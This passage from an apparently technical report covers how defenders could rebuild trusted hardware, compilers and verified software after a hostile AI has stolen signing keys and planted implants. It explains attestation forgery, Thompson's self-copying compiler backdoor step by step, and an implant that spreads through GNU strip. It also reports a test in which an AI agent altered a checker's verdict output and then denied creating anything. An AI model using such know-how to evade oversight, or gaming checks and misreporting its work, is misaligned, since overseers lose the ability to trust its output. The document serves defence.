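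On 31 March 2026 Mark Ermolov, a researcher at Positive Technologies, claimed to have extracted a key that encrypts the SGX secrets of Intel's Gemini Lake processors. CyberMaterial's *Intel Faces SGX Vulnerability Concerns* reports his earlier statement that all chips of the same microarchitecture share this key. Intel (2026) replied that he had physical access to the machines, which were outdated and badly configured, and that only Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh were affected.

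### Keys that the owner installs

An owner can replace the platform key and approve only boot loaders they have signed. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, points to a tool that replaces the PKfail test keys. On a machine with the owner's keys, an AI that has stolen Microsoft's signing key cannot approve a boot loader. Some graphics and network cards carry drivers signed by Microsoft, so the owner has to approve those drivers one by one.

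Owner-installed keys also help with old machines. Microsoft's 2011 certificates expire between June and October 2026. Computers that lack the replacements will still start, but they will stop receiving new Windows boot loaders and lists of revoked code. An owner who signs both can keep a recovery-kit machine up to date without Microsoft.

These keys do not protect against an AI that can sign firmware as the manufacturer, because altered firmware can ignore the owner's lists. The AI would still have to get the altered firmware onto the machine. Defenders should turn off automatic firmware updates, compare copies of each new version from more than one source, and then install it with an external programmer.

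*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that organisations certify the unique number of each of their processors. A checker then accepts an attestation report only if the number in the manufacturer's evidence matches one that the organisation has certified. This stops a thief who has extracted a key from a processor that the organisation hasn't certified, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that processor's number. But the design assumes that the manufacturer is trustworthy, so it would not stop an AI that has the manufacturer's signing key and could issue a certificate tying its own key to a certified number.

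Certifying the attestation key itself would remove that assumption. Sakurai rejected this because the processors' keys change with each security update, and recertifying them would be a nuisance in a large data centre. TPM attestation keys don't have to change with each update, and the work would be manageable in a clean environment of a few hundred machines. Staff would connect each machine to the checker by cable, have the machine's TPM create a new key, and write the key's fingerprint on paper. The checker would then ignore the manufacturer's certificates. A key created after delivery is not in the factory's records, though an AI might still guess it if the TPM had a rigged random-number generator like the one Becker and colleagues designed.

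### OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for roots of trust. OpenTitan, which Google started in 2019 and the non-profit lowRISC runs, has a design for a complete security chip. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a block that chipmakers can build into a larger processor to measure its first firmware and sign the measurement.

With an open design, reviewers can read the circuits and the permanent start-up code. Shen and Qin had to reverse engineer AMD's protections. If AMD had published them, more reviewers might have noticed the unprotected fuses earlier. But publishing a design does not show that the factory built it, and somebody still has to sign the chip's updates. If the AI holds the signing key, it can replace the firmware, and the open source code only makes the replacement easier to recognise for someone who can read out the firmware.

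Caliptra can partly protect against the theft of factory records. It can derive one of its identity keys from both the factory's secret and random bits that the owner adds after delivery, so a thief with only the factory's records can't compute that key. Developers run OpenTitan on FPGA boards, so defenders could load it onto boards stored before the attack, although an FPGA protects secrets less well against someone with physical access to it.

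### Chips from different manufacturers

Defenders could accept a machine only if chips from several manufacturers agree. If an AI has an independent 10 per cent chance of holding each of three manufacturers' keys, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of holding all three and a 2.8 per cent chance of holding at least two. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of a single theft that exposes all three, the chance that it holds them all rises to about 5.1 per cent. The second case is more realistic because manufacturers share suppliers. AMI's test keys ended up in many companies' products, and Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* reports that several device makers had used the same Boot Guard keys.

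The chips must also get their information separately. Two TPMs on one motherboard will hold the same false record if the same altered firmware sends it to both. A separate security chip that reads the firmware directly from flash memory gives a better second check, though it cannot monitor what the processor does with the code. If a job has one correct result, operators can compare the outputs of two unrelated machines without relying on any manufacturer's signature.

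### Replacing the parts

Some failures can be fixed only by replacing hardware. On many servers the TPM is a cheap plug-in module, but a leaked Boot Guard key usually requires a new motherboard, and a Milan server whose secret has leaked needs a new processor before anyone can rely on its reports.

Replacing a part helps only if the AI doesn't have the new part's secrets. If the manufacturer's records were stolen, the AI may already have a copy of the secret in an identical replacement. A part from before the attack may have the same problem, so defenders should create new keys on it and register them by hand. If the part can't create its own keys, they can still use it in a locked room where nobody relies on its attestations.

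### A valid attestation signed with a stolen key

A checker cannot recognise a forged report by examining it, because a signature made with the stolen key is as valid as the device's own. The formula for failed searches shows what such a report is worth. Let s be the chance that the AI can forge reports, and f the chance that a machine with an implant passes a genuine attestation. The miss rate is then

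m = s + (1 − s)f.

If half the machines contain implants and f is 1 per cent, a valid report that the AI could not have forged lowers the chance that a machine has an implant from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. If s is 20 per cent, the chance falls only to about 17 per cent. If the AI certainly has the key, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

When a key is known or strongly suspected to be stolen, the checker should treat a valid report signed with it as an unsigned claim. The checker should not release passwords or encryption keys based on the report, and staff should replace any it has released since the earliest possible date of the theft. Reports dated before the theft deserve no more trust unless the checker kept its own copies somewhere the AI couldn't write. A report that fails the check is still a good reason to disconnect the machine.

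The checker's staff should not wait for the manufacturer to withdraw the key. Unmitigated Risk notes that in 2022 vulnerable SGX machines kept their trusted status for months after researchers published the flaws. Defenders can keep their own list of registered machines and remove one in seconds. Chuang and colleagues similarly suggest accepting only particular processors in places known to be secure. A list of processor numbers alone would not stop an AI that could forge the manufacturer's certificates, so someone has to inspect important machines in person.

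### Uses at each level of compromise

At level 1, both mechanisms are worth using as they are. An AI with administrator rights cannot sign a new boot loader, and if it changes the existing one, the TPM's record will change. Defenders need to keep the list of revoked loaders current and install the EntrySign fix, because failing to do either could let an administrator undermine these checks.

At level 2, the mechanisms work only after defenders have rewritten the firmware from outside. Defenders should then install their own Secure Boot keys, compute their own known-good values and seal the disk's key to those values. If an implant later gets into the firmware or boot loader, the disk should fail to unlock, as long as the code that takes the first measurement is intact. Staff must expect the same failure after every legitimate update, and should plan each update in advance so that they don't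 learn to ignore the failure.

At level 3, a manufacturer's certificate is no longer evidence that a remote machine is genuine. Staff can still use keys they registered in person to detect changes to a machine's start-up software, even if the AI has all the manufacturer's signing keys, but only if the TPM and processor are sound. At every level, the TPM's registers identify software only by its hash, so they would still match for an operating system built by a tampered compiler.

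## Rebuilding compilers and operating systems from a small binary seed

Defenders cannot repair a tampered compiler just by recompiling it from clean source, because the only compiler they have may be the tampered one.

### Thompson's attack

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how an implant can survive in a compiler after every trace of it has gone from the source code. He began with a harmless example from the C compiler, which is itself written in C. To make the symbol `\v` stand for the vertical tab, character number 11, the compiler's author first has to write 11 in the source, because the existing compiler does not recognise `\v`. Once the new compiler is running, the author can replace the 11 with `\v`. The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiler builds it into the next one.

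A backdoor can spread in the same way:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the source of the login program. When the compiler meets it, the result is a login program that also accepts a password of the attacker's choice.
2. The attacker adds more code that recognises the source of the compiler itself and puts both additions into the new compiler. This code has to contain a copy of itself, like a program that prints its own source.
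3. The attacker compiles the altered source with the ordinary compiler and installs the result.
4. The attacker restores the original source.

Compiling the clean compiler source with the compromised compiler produces another compiler with the implant, and compiling the clean login program with it produces a login program with the backdoor. A reviewer can't find either by reading the source code, because both exist only in the binaries.

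Ten years before Thompson, Paul Karger and Roger Schell described the danger in a security evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. They warned that in a compiler written in its own language "the trap door can maintain itself, even when the compiler is recompiled" (quoted in Wheeler 2009, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*). Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force report that he could no longer identify.

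According to Wheeler's web page on the subject, Thompson actually put such a compiler into use, though it never left his organisation. A mistake made the compiler grow by one byte at each rebuild. The people who noticed this experimented with the compiler until they broke the self-copying part, and Thompson was not sure that they ever realised what it was.

Attackers have since used tampered compilers that do not copy themselves. In 2015 they persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit version of Apple's Xcode programming tools. The security company FireEye estimated that it added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps. Wheeler's only example of a self-copying compiler found in actual use is one programmer's anecdote about a compiler that a former graduate student had tampered with.

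Thompson's implant must recognise the compiler's source to spread, so a large enough change to that source stops it. Wheeler notes that an attacker can reduce this risk by including many narrow tests, so that some still work when others fail.

### An implant in a tool that is not a compiler

Thompson pointed out that he could have used any program that handles programs, such as an assembler. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the attack with GNU strip, a utility that removes debugging information from finished programs. Strip never reads source code, so changes to the source do not stop the attack from spreading.

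The target was NixOS, a Linux distribution (an operating system packaged with a large collection of other software). NixOS builds itself from a seed of about 20 ready-made programs, including a compiler and a copy of strip. After compiling a package, the build system normally runs strip on the result. When the package is strip itself, the old copy processes the new one, so an implant in the old copy can write itself into the new one. Each infected copy can then infect the next, along with every other program it processes.

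The researchers altered only the copy of strip in the seed and then built a complete graphical installer from unmodified source. It contained 3,791 programs that a user can start from the command line, and all of them printed the researchers' marker message except Firefox, whose build skips strip. Every package compiled, and the installer passed all its functional tests, including one that installs the system from scratch. The finished build tools had no link to the seed, so a list of their components would not have led investigators to it.

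This was a laboratory attack, and the researchers deliberately made it easy to notice. Their prototype worked only on programs for one type of processor and did not infect shared libraries. They expect that a real attacker could pass the implant only from one copy of `strip` to the next, perhaps for years, until it reached its target. They also examined close to 40 other tools in the NixOS build. Patchelf, which changes where a finished program looks for its libraries, meets all the conditions for carrying the same attack. The copying commands `install` and `cp` are plausible carriers too. At level 2, defenders therefore have to suspect every tool that handles a finished program, as well as the compiler.

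### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's method of catching Thompson's attack uses a second, unrelated compiler. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a short 1998 posting. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, worked out when it is valid and produced a machine-checked proof. Here, A is the suspect compiler, S is its source code and T is the independent compiler.

1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A. If it is not, the team does not yet know exactly how A's makers built it, and has to find out before going on.
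2. Compile S with T, and call the result B.
3. Compile S with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

A and B are different files, because A and T translate the same source into different machine code. But A and B are both compiled from S, so without an implant they must give the same output for the same input. A compiles S into a copy of itself, so B must also compile S into a copy of A, which makes C identical to A. If A contains Thompson's implant, A still reproduces itself in step 1, including the implant. B has no implant, so C has none either, and the comparison in step 4 fails.

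These steps assume that A's makers compiled it with itself, as is common. If they used an older version, the team uses that version in step 1 and its source in step 2.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. It exposed the implant in a small Lisp compiler that another researcher had corrupted, and confirmed a clean Lisp compiler, the small C compiler TinyCC and the much larger GCC, the usual compiler on Linux. Recreating the copy of GCC shipped with the Fedora distribution was difficult, even with help from Fedora's sponsor, Red Hat, because distributors did not always record how they had built a compiler.

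The result depends on several assumptions:

- T, its operating system and the program that compares the files contain no implant that affects this particular job. Other implants do not matter.
- T gives every language feature used in S the meaning that S requires.
- The compiler that S describes always gives the same output for the same input.
- The file that the team compares is the file that people run. To make sure of this despite a tampered operating system, the team should read the disk on a different machine.

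A match shows only that A corresponds to S. If S contains a backdoor, A and C will both have it. An attacker could also put an implant in the source of one version and remove it from the next, a trick Wheeler calls a pop-up attack. Reviewers therefore have to examine every version the team uses to build another, not just the last.

An attacker can defeat the comparison by putting an implant in T that has exactly the same effect as the one in A, but must do so before knowing which compiler the defenders will choose. Wheeler concludes that the defender has the advantage, which is rare in computer security. The advantage is smaller against an AI that has controlled the package servers, since it might have altered every popular compiler. The team would then need a compiler from a disc that predates the AI, or a newly written one, which can be slow and simple because it has to compile only one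 program.

Evron (2009), discussing the dissertation with Wheeler on a mailing list, objected that the second system must also be trustworthy, and so on without end. Wheeler agreed that people must eventually accept some set of components, but argued that checking one system against another is not blind faith. A compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness would not solve this problem either. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) points out that the proof of CompCert, the best-known such compiler, leaves open whether the compiler's own binary is trustworthy.

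### Reproducible builds and the strip attack

A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source in the same specified environment gets bit-for-bit identical output. Several parties can then rebuild a package and agree on whether the distributor's copy is genuine, which is the stated aim of Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work. The check can catch an intruder who has altered a single build server, as one did at the software company SolarWinds.

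In June 2026 the Reproducible Builds project obtained identical results for 36,485 packages, or 95.4 per cent, of Debian's next release for ordinary PC processors. Another 3.3 per cent compiled but gave differing results, and most of the rest failed to compile. Borisov (2026) reports in *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* that Debian no longer admits packages that fail this reproducibility check to "testing", the collection that becomes its next release.

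The remaining few per cent are hard to fix. The reproducibility rate for an earlier Debian release was already 95.2 per cent in November 2023, according to *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025). Of the 422 problems known at that time, 30 per cent involved dates and times in the output, 17 per cent involved randomness and 16 per cent involved directory names. Such differences are usually harmless, but they make a malicious one harder to notice.

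Independent checkers also have to rebuild the packages that people download. Reproducible Builds now runs a service that does this for Debian, reproduce.debian.net. The service needs a record of the tools used to build each package, which Debian keeps in .buildinfo files, a format that dates to 2014 (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*). Drexel and colleagues ran a checker for another distribution, Arch Linux, on a refurbished desktop PC with 16 gigabytes of memory. The largest packages needed at least twice as much memory, but a university or a company could easily afford a machine with that much.

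Even a hundred matching rebuilds would not have exposed the altered strip, because anyone who follows the NixOS recipe starts from the same seed, runs the same altered strip and gets the same altered programs, bit for bit. Courtès (2022) had already pointed out that making a malicious build process reproducible only means that it produces the malicious program every time. Malka and colleagues argue that double-compiling would miss their attack for a similar reason. The team would change the compiler but run the same strip on both results, so A and C would contain the same implant and match.

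Wheeler's proof still holds, because a tampered strip violates his first assumption. In 2009 he also proposed a broader version, in which "the compiler" means every program used in the build, or even all the software on the machine. Diversifying every tool should catch the strip attack, provided each replacement has a separate ancestry. A newer GNU strip from the same distribution would not be enough, because the implant passes from one version to the next. The team must also compare the finished packages, because the compiler's output before strip runs would look clean on both sides.

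As with compilers, the team has to check tools such as GNU strip in two rounds. It first uses unrelated tools to build GNU strip and all the other standard tools from source. It then uses the newly built tools to build everything again, and compares the resulting files with the suspect ones. The team can't just compare GNU strip's output with a competing product's, because the two will often differ slightly even when neither tool has been compromised.

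Malka and colleagues did not test this defence, and Wheeler left rebuilding an entire operating system to future work. Finding an unrelated substitute for every tool would take a lot of effort, and the alternative is to start with almost no tools.

### From 357 bytes to GCC

Guix, a distribution that builds software much as NixOS does, used to start from about 250 megabytes of ready-made programs. Printed in hexadecimal at 1,500 bytes a page, they would fill about 167,000 pages. Janneke Nieuwenhuizen and other developers spent years replacing them with smaller programs that people could build from source. In 2023, *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that Guix now built its more than 22,000 packages from a binary seed of 357 bytes.

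The seed is a program called hex0, which reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file, ignores comments and writes the corresponding bytes. The pair 58, for example, becomes a byte with the value 5 × 16 + 8 = 88. Anyone who knows a processor's instruction codes can write a program in this form, but it is tedious because a jump instruction must give the distance to its target in bytes, and inserting one instruction changes the distance for every jump that passes over it. The next programs in the chain automate this kind of work, and each makes the one after it easier to write.

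| Stage | What it does | Form of its source |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns hexadecimal digits into bytes | Hexadecimal digits with comments |
| hex1 and hex2 | Work out the distances between labelled places in a program | Hexadecimal digits, then digits with labels |
| M0 | Lets programmers use names for instructions | Digits with labels |
| cc_x86 | Compiles a small part of the C language | Named instructions |
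| M2-Planet | Compiles a larger part of C | Simple C |
| Mes | Runs programs in the language Scheme | About 5,000 lines of simple C |
| MesCC | Compiles enough C to build TinyCC | Scheme |
| TinyCC | Compiles ordinary C | C, with about 30 changes so that MesCC can compile it |
| GCC 2.95.3 | Compiles C, using old versions of the standard tools | C |
| GCC 4.9.4 | Compiles C and C++ | C and C++ |

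*The Full Source Bootstrap* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2022), the set of changes that added the chain to Guix, lists several helper programs that the early part also produces. One joins files, another identifies the processor, and a tiny shell called kaem runs a list of commands. After TinyCC, the chain builds old versions of gzip, make and patch before it reaches GCC.

The bootstrap goes through old versions of GCC because GCC has needed a C++ compiler to build it since version 4.8, released in 2013. Defenders could check the source of GCC 2.95.3, released in 2001, against a disc from that time. Mes, M2-Planet and the changes to TinyCC are much newer, so people need to put them in a recovery kit before an attack. The team can use GCC 4.9.4 to build a current GCC, and then build the Linux kernel and the rest of the operating system.

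Other languages need their own bootstrap chains. Courtès reports that Guix also builds the Java tools and the Rust and OCaml compilers from source.

### What a person can check by hand

A person can check all of hex0 using a printout and the processor's manual. For example, one line of the source contains the digits 58 and a comment that the instruction fetches the number of arguments. In the manual, 58 is the code for POP EAX, which takes a value from the top of the stack, an area of memory where programs keep temporary data. The person checks every instruction this way and works out whether the whole program does what its comments describe.

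The checker must also confirm that the seed file contains exactly those bytes. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, a chapter of its manual, gives a short command that removes the comments and converts the digits, and the result should equal the seed. That command could give a false answer on a suspect computer. Printing the seed's 714 digits from a simple machine and having two people compare them with the listing is safer, and takes about half an hour at five seconds a byte. One of the discrete-logic computers described earlier could also do the comparison.

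After hex0, people only have to review source code. The listings up to M2-Planet are short enough for a small team to read. At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 25 hours for the 5,000 lines of Mes, and longer for MesCC and its libraries. GCC has millions of lines, too many for anyone to read with the same care, so its protection has to come from the age of the source and the many people who have worked on it. Pop-up attacks are a particular concern because the chain uses many old versions, and an implant in any of them could pass to everything that follows.

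The 357-byte figure excludes a small, ready-made copy of kaem that Guix's 2022 recipe also starts from. That copy is optional, because hex0 can build kaem from kaem's listing, and a person could type the first commands instead.

### The kernel and the Guile program

The more serious objection is that hex0 does not run by itself. In Guix it runs on an existing Linux kernel, which handles every file that any stage reads or writes. A ready-made copy of Guile, a program that runs Scheme code, controls the build. Guile unpacks the source code, starts each stage and copies the finished programs into place. This copy of Guile is about 25 megabytes, more than 70,000 times the size of hex0.

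The strip attack gives defenders reason to take this objection seriously. In NixOS, the commands that copy finished programs could plausibly carry an implant, and Guile does the same copying in the Guix chain. Nobody has published such an attack on Guile, but checking hex0 by hand does not verify the program that copies its output. Janneke acknowledged the problem in 2023 and described work to make Mes run more of the tools that still needed Guile. According to the same announcement, the chain supported only PC processors, and versions for ARM and RISC-V were still in progress.

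A separate volunteer project, live-bootstrap, answers part of the objection. It runs the same early stages without Guile, from plain lists of commands, and can start on a PC that has no operating system. A kernel of a few kilobytes, builder-hex0, loads from the disk and provides just enough for the first programs to read files and run one another. Its source, like that of hex0, is a commented listing of hexadecimal digits, so people can check it the same way, though it takes longer. When the chain reaches TinyCC, it compiles Fiwix, a small Unix-like kernel, and later builds Linux. The project also regenerates files that source packages usually include ready-made, such as the long scripts that prepare a build, because reviewers rarely read them.

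Builder-hex0 still uses the PC's BIOS to read the disk. The team therefore needs a PC whose firmware it has rewritten from outside the machine. The PC must also be old enough to start in BIOS mode, which many recent models no longer offer. The team also has to trust the processor and memory. Live-bootstrap works, but nobody has used it to recover from an attack.

### Running the chain on two unlike machines

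Running the chain twice on different machines is the best available check on the hardware and software beneath it. According to Wheeler's page, the developers of Mes did something similar when they compiled Mes on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and got identical files every time. Wheeler welcomed the result but thought it added only limited confidence, because all three systems used Linux, GCC and the same standard C library.

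A recovery team should choose machines with less in common. One could be a PC sealed before the attack, running live-bootstrap without an operating system. The other could be Somlo's FPGA computer, which has a RISC-V processor and would need an emulator, a program that imitates a PC's processor, to run PC programs. Neither machine should be connected to a network, and a different group should run each one.

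1. Each group takes the seed listing and the source code from its own known-good copy. The groups compare printed hashes to make sure that they have the same files.
2. Each group puts the seed on its machine, reads it back and checks it against the listing by hand.
3. Both run the chain with the same settings, including the date, the directory names and the order of the steps.
4. After each stage, both print the SHA-256 hash of every file that the stage produced, and people compare the printouts.
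5. If two hashes differ, both groups stop. They find the first stage that differs and look for the cause before they use either result.
6. At the end, they take out both disks and compare the finished files on a third machine, in case one of the computers has been showing one file and running another.

Speed limits how much of the chain the FPGA computer can run. Suppose it is 200 times slower than the PC and emulation slows it by another factor of ten. If the PC takes ten seconds to run the stages up to M2-Planet and five hours to run the whole chain, the FPGA computer would need about five and a half hours for those stages and more than a year for the whole chain.

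For the later stages, the team can use diverse double-compiling instead. The FPGA computer runs its own compiler at full speed, without the emulator, to build a version of GCC 4.9.4 that runs on the FPGA but produces programs for a PC. It then uses that version to build GCC 4.9.4 for the PC, and the team compares the result with the one from the chain. If each build would take a PC an hour, the two would take the FPGA computer about 17 days. The FPGA computer's own compiler should preferably be unrelated to GCC. Wheeler considers it an improvement to use a different processor type, because an implant would have to work on both types and have the same effect on the result.

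Another option is a chain that starts from a Unix shell, the program that reads typed commands. Wheeler's page lists work from January 2026 by Laurent Huberdeau on a C toolchain that starts this way. Several unrelated shells exist, so an implant in one of them, or in hex0's kernel, would be unlikely to affect both chains in the same way.

Most mismatches will probably have harmless causes, such as a date in a file. The groups may get so used to these that they dismiss a mismatch caused by tampering. To test themselves, they can have a colleague secretly alter a tool on one machine before a rehearsal. If they do not trace the resulting mismatch to that tool, they are not ready to interpret mismatches in the actual rebuild.

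Matching hashes are strong evidence against an implant in only one of the machines. They are no evidence against a backdoor in the shared source code. An AI that expected this procedure might also have prepared implants for both machines, but it would have needed to reach a PC in a sealed box and an FPGA whose processor the team had not yet loaded, and to make both produce the same wrong files.

Once the team has a compiler it trusts, it can find out how much existing software it can keep. The Guix command `guix challenge` compares locally built packages with the copies on download servers. If the team builds a package with its new tools and the server's copy is identical, other people can install that copy without compiling it themselves. A match covers only that package, so the team should build every package it plans to install in the clean environment, starting with those that run with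 full privileges.

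## Software with machine-checked proofs

Even a trustworthy compiler will translate a backdoor that is already in the source code, and a modern system has too much code for people to rule out backdoors by reading it. For a few small, critical programs, defenders can get better evidence through formal verification, in which someone writes a mathematical proof that the program does what a precise description requires, and a computer checks every step.

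### A proof about a very small program

Take a program that finds the absolute value of a number x. If x is negative, it returns −x, and otherwise it returns x. A proof about it has four ingredients:

- The specification requires that the result is never negative and equals either x or −x.
- The implementation is the program itself.
- The assumptions include a processor that compares and negates numbers correctly.
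- The checker is a separate program that examines the proof.

The proof has two cases. If x is zero or more, the program returns x, which meets both requirements. If x is negative, it returns −x, which is positive. But if x is a 32-bit number, the checker will reject the second case, because these numbers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647 and the lowest has no positive counterpart. The author has to change the program or add the assumption that x is never the lowest number. The corrected proof then covers the other 4,294,967,295 inputs without anyone running the program.

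The specification needs as much care as the proof. If it required only that the result is never negative, a program that always returned 0 would pass.

Theorems about real software have the same form. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example from the operating-system kernel seL4. If no object in the kernel points to something that no longer exists, swapping two valid access permissions does not change that. Human experts proved this in three steps. When language models tried, they often cited supporting theorems that did not exist.

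### Why defenders can use proofs from a suspect AI

Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq help people write proofs, then pass them to a core checker that applies only the basic rules of logic. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that this core is the smallest part of Lean and the one users must trust most. The checker rejects any proof that relies on an invented theorem, so invented theorems only waste time. Defenders can rely on a proof from a dishonest author as long as the checker is sound and people they trust wrote the specification.

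Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example that shows how much easier checking is than searching. Four conditions on x and y cannot all be true: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". A solver, a program that searches for such contradictions, can record its answer in two steps:

1. x must be true. If it were false, the first condition would make y true and the second would make it false.
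2. With x true, the third condition makes y true and the fourth makes it false, which is a contradiction.

Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker only has to follow them. Philipp's checkers handled records of up to 4.6 gigabytes in this way.

This method is compatible with Cohen's theorem, which rules out a perfect virus detector, because the checker does not have to judge every program. Whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof, and defenders discard any program without one, including some that are harmless.

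Proof files can be dangerous to open, however. Lean's manual warns that building a malicious library can compromise the computer, after which no further check means anything. It recommends a stricter procedure for risky cases, among which it lists "unaligned AI". A recovery team could adapt it like this:

1. People write the specification on a machine in the clean environment.
2. The suspect AI writes the program and proof on an isolated machine.
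3. A disposable machine builds the proof and exports it as a plain list of logical steps.
4. Staff carry the list and the source code on a write-once disc to an offline checking machine.
5. Two independently written checkers, which the team has compiled with its rebuilt tools, examine the list. Staff confirm that it proves the theorem they wrote, about the program they received.
6. Staff compile the proved source themselves, because the AI could supply a different binary.

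A program proved correct can still do anything that its specification does not forbid. Philipp points out that a program could copy its input to an extra output channel and still satisfy his theorem. Specifications for AI-written software should therefore list every output the program may produce.

### Proved kernels, compilers and cryptography

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel that stays small by leaving drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. When its developers finished their first proof in 2009, it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and would fill about 3,500 printed pages. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) puts the effort at 22 person-years.

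The first proof showed that the C code follows its specification. The developers later proved that the specification keeps programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they also showed that the machine code matches the C code on some processors, so users there no longer have to trust the compiler or linker. If Thompson's implant added a backdoor to the kernel, this check should fail. The check relies partly on automatic solvers, including Z3, which the developers consider less certain than Isabelle.

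The CompCert C compiler took six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof, about eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. The proof guarantees that the compiled program behaves as the C source allows, provided the source doesn't break the rules of C. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with random programs and found that every one produced wrong output. CompCert's errors were in parts that the proof did not yet cover.

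CakeML, a compiler for a language in the ML family, has a proof that covers its own binary, which CompCert lacks. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source inside a proof assistant, which produced a theorem about the resulting machine code. Few existing programs are written in CakeML's language, but defenders could write a new proof checker in it.

EverCrypt is a library of verified code for encryption, hashing and signatures. Its proofs show that the functions compute the right results, make no memory errors and, at the level of the source code, do not let secrets affect their timing. Philipp notes that users must trust Z3 and the F* proof language. He found that recent versions of Z3 gave wrong answers, though only in a feature for finite sets and under unusual settings.

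### Proofs that extend to the processor

In 2019 CakeML's developers connected their compiler to Silver, a simple processor they had also proved correct. One chain of theorems links a program's behaviour to the description of the processor's circuits, and the team ran programs on an FPGA. The method can handle programs as large as a compiler or a proof checker, and a recovery team needs a proof checker most.

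A team at MIT built a smaller but more complete device in 2021, a lamp that people turn on and off over a network. The team's proof covers the control program, its compiler, the network driver and a RISC-V processor. It relates incoming packets to the signals that turn the lamp on and off, so an attacker can't use a malformed packet to take over the controller.

Neither theorem covers anything below the circuit description. Defenders still have to trust the tools that turn that description into an FPGA configuration, and they must inspect the chip by other means. Neither system has a general-purpose operating system.

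### The helicopter trials

Between 2012 and 2017, DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested software with machine-checked proofs against professional attackers in a programme called HACMS. One test vehicle was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers moved its mission computer to seL4 and confined the camera software, with its own copy of Linux, to a virtual machine (an isolated environment that imitates a separate computer).

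The attackers had six weeks and full control of that Linux system. They could crash the camera software but could not escape the virtual machine to disrupt the rest of the helicopter. This is good evidence for isolation, because the attackers started inside and most of the software around them was ordinary code. It is weaker evidence that isolation would hold against a hostile AI, which might search for longer or control the hardware.

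Defenders could use the same arrangement for old software they cannot replace. If an AI broke into a 2020 copy of Linux in one virtual machine, it would not automatically get the signing keys in another.

### Proofs written by AI

AI systems went from proving selected theorems to proving whole programs within about a year. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models proved 38 per cent of sampled theorems from FSCQ, a formally verified file system. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) reported a model that proved 52 per cent of 660 seL4 theorems. The previous best was 27 per cent, on a different set of theorems. The model is small enough to run locally, so defenders could store a copy in a recovery kit.

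By September, AI agents had helped to prove all of xv6, a small teaching kernel from MIT. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about the 8,725 machine instructions compiled from 6,657 lines of source. The work, including the underlying framework, took 102 days and uncovered bugs in the kernel. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines per line of source, compared with 27 for seL4's first proof. The researchers did not have to read it, because Rocq checked it.

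In two other projects, one person directed the agents. *SafeJIT* (2026) is a JavaScript engine, the part of a browser that runs code from websites, and its proof for RISC-V processors took four weeks. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports five weeks of work on a chain of proofs from an application down to a processor design, which Hickey then sent for manufacture. Both accounts come from the developers. Outsiders can recheck the proofs, but they have to judge whether the theorems are the right ones to prove.

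Philipp's project documents its failures in the most detail. AI agents wrote all the specifications, proofs and code for a set of proved checkers, and a human reviewed only the specifications. One specification failed four of its six independent reviews, although the agents' own validation tool reported complete success each time. In a later test, Philipp told agents to try to deceive the project's checks. One agent altered the function that prints a checker's verdict and then reported that it had created nothing.

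### What a complete computer would lack

A machine that only signs files could be mostly proved software, with small drivers for a keyboard and screen. An ordinary server or office computer needs much more:

| Part | Nearest proved version | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | seL4 | Proofs of the boot code and assembly language |
| Compiler | CompCert, CakeML | Support for languages such as C++ and Rust |
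| Cryptography | EverCrypt | A theorem that joins it to the kernel |
| File system | FSCQ | The speed and features of an ordinary file system |
| Network and drivers | MIT's lamp controller | Nearly all common devices |
| Browser and office programs | SafeJIT, for JavaScript | Nearly everything else |
| Processor | Silver, MIT's RISC-V design | Speed, and evidence about the finished chip |

The theorems about these parts also cannot simply be combined, because seL4's main proofs are in Isabelle, CompCert's are in Rocq and CakeML's are in HOL4. AI may make translation between proof assistants easier. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported CompCert to Lean in six weeks.

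A small server might need 100,000 more lines of proved code for its drivers, network, files and main program. seL4's developers proved about 340 lines per person-year, so at their rate this would take nearly 300 person-years. At the xv6 project's rate of 65 lines a day, one project would need a little over four years. Ten projects might finish in five months if the work divided neatly, which it rarely does. A desktop system of 30 million lines would take one project about 1,260 years at the same rate. These figures are crude, because effort depends on more than length, but they suggest that proofs could soon cover small servers and signing machines, while most office software will need isolation instead.

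### Flaws in the checkers

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. An attacker who can prove one false statement can use it to prove any other statement, including that a program with a backdoor is safe.

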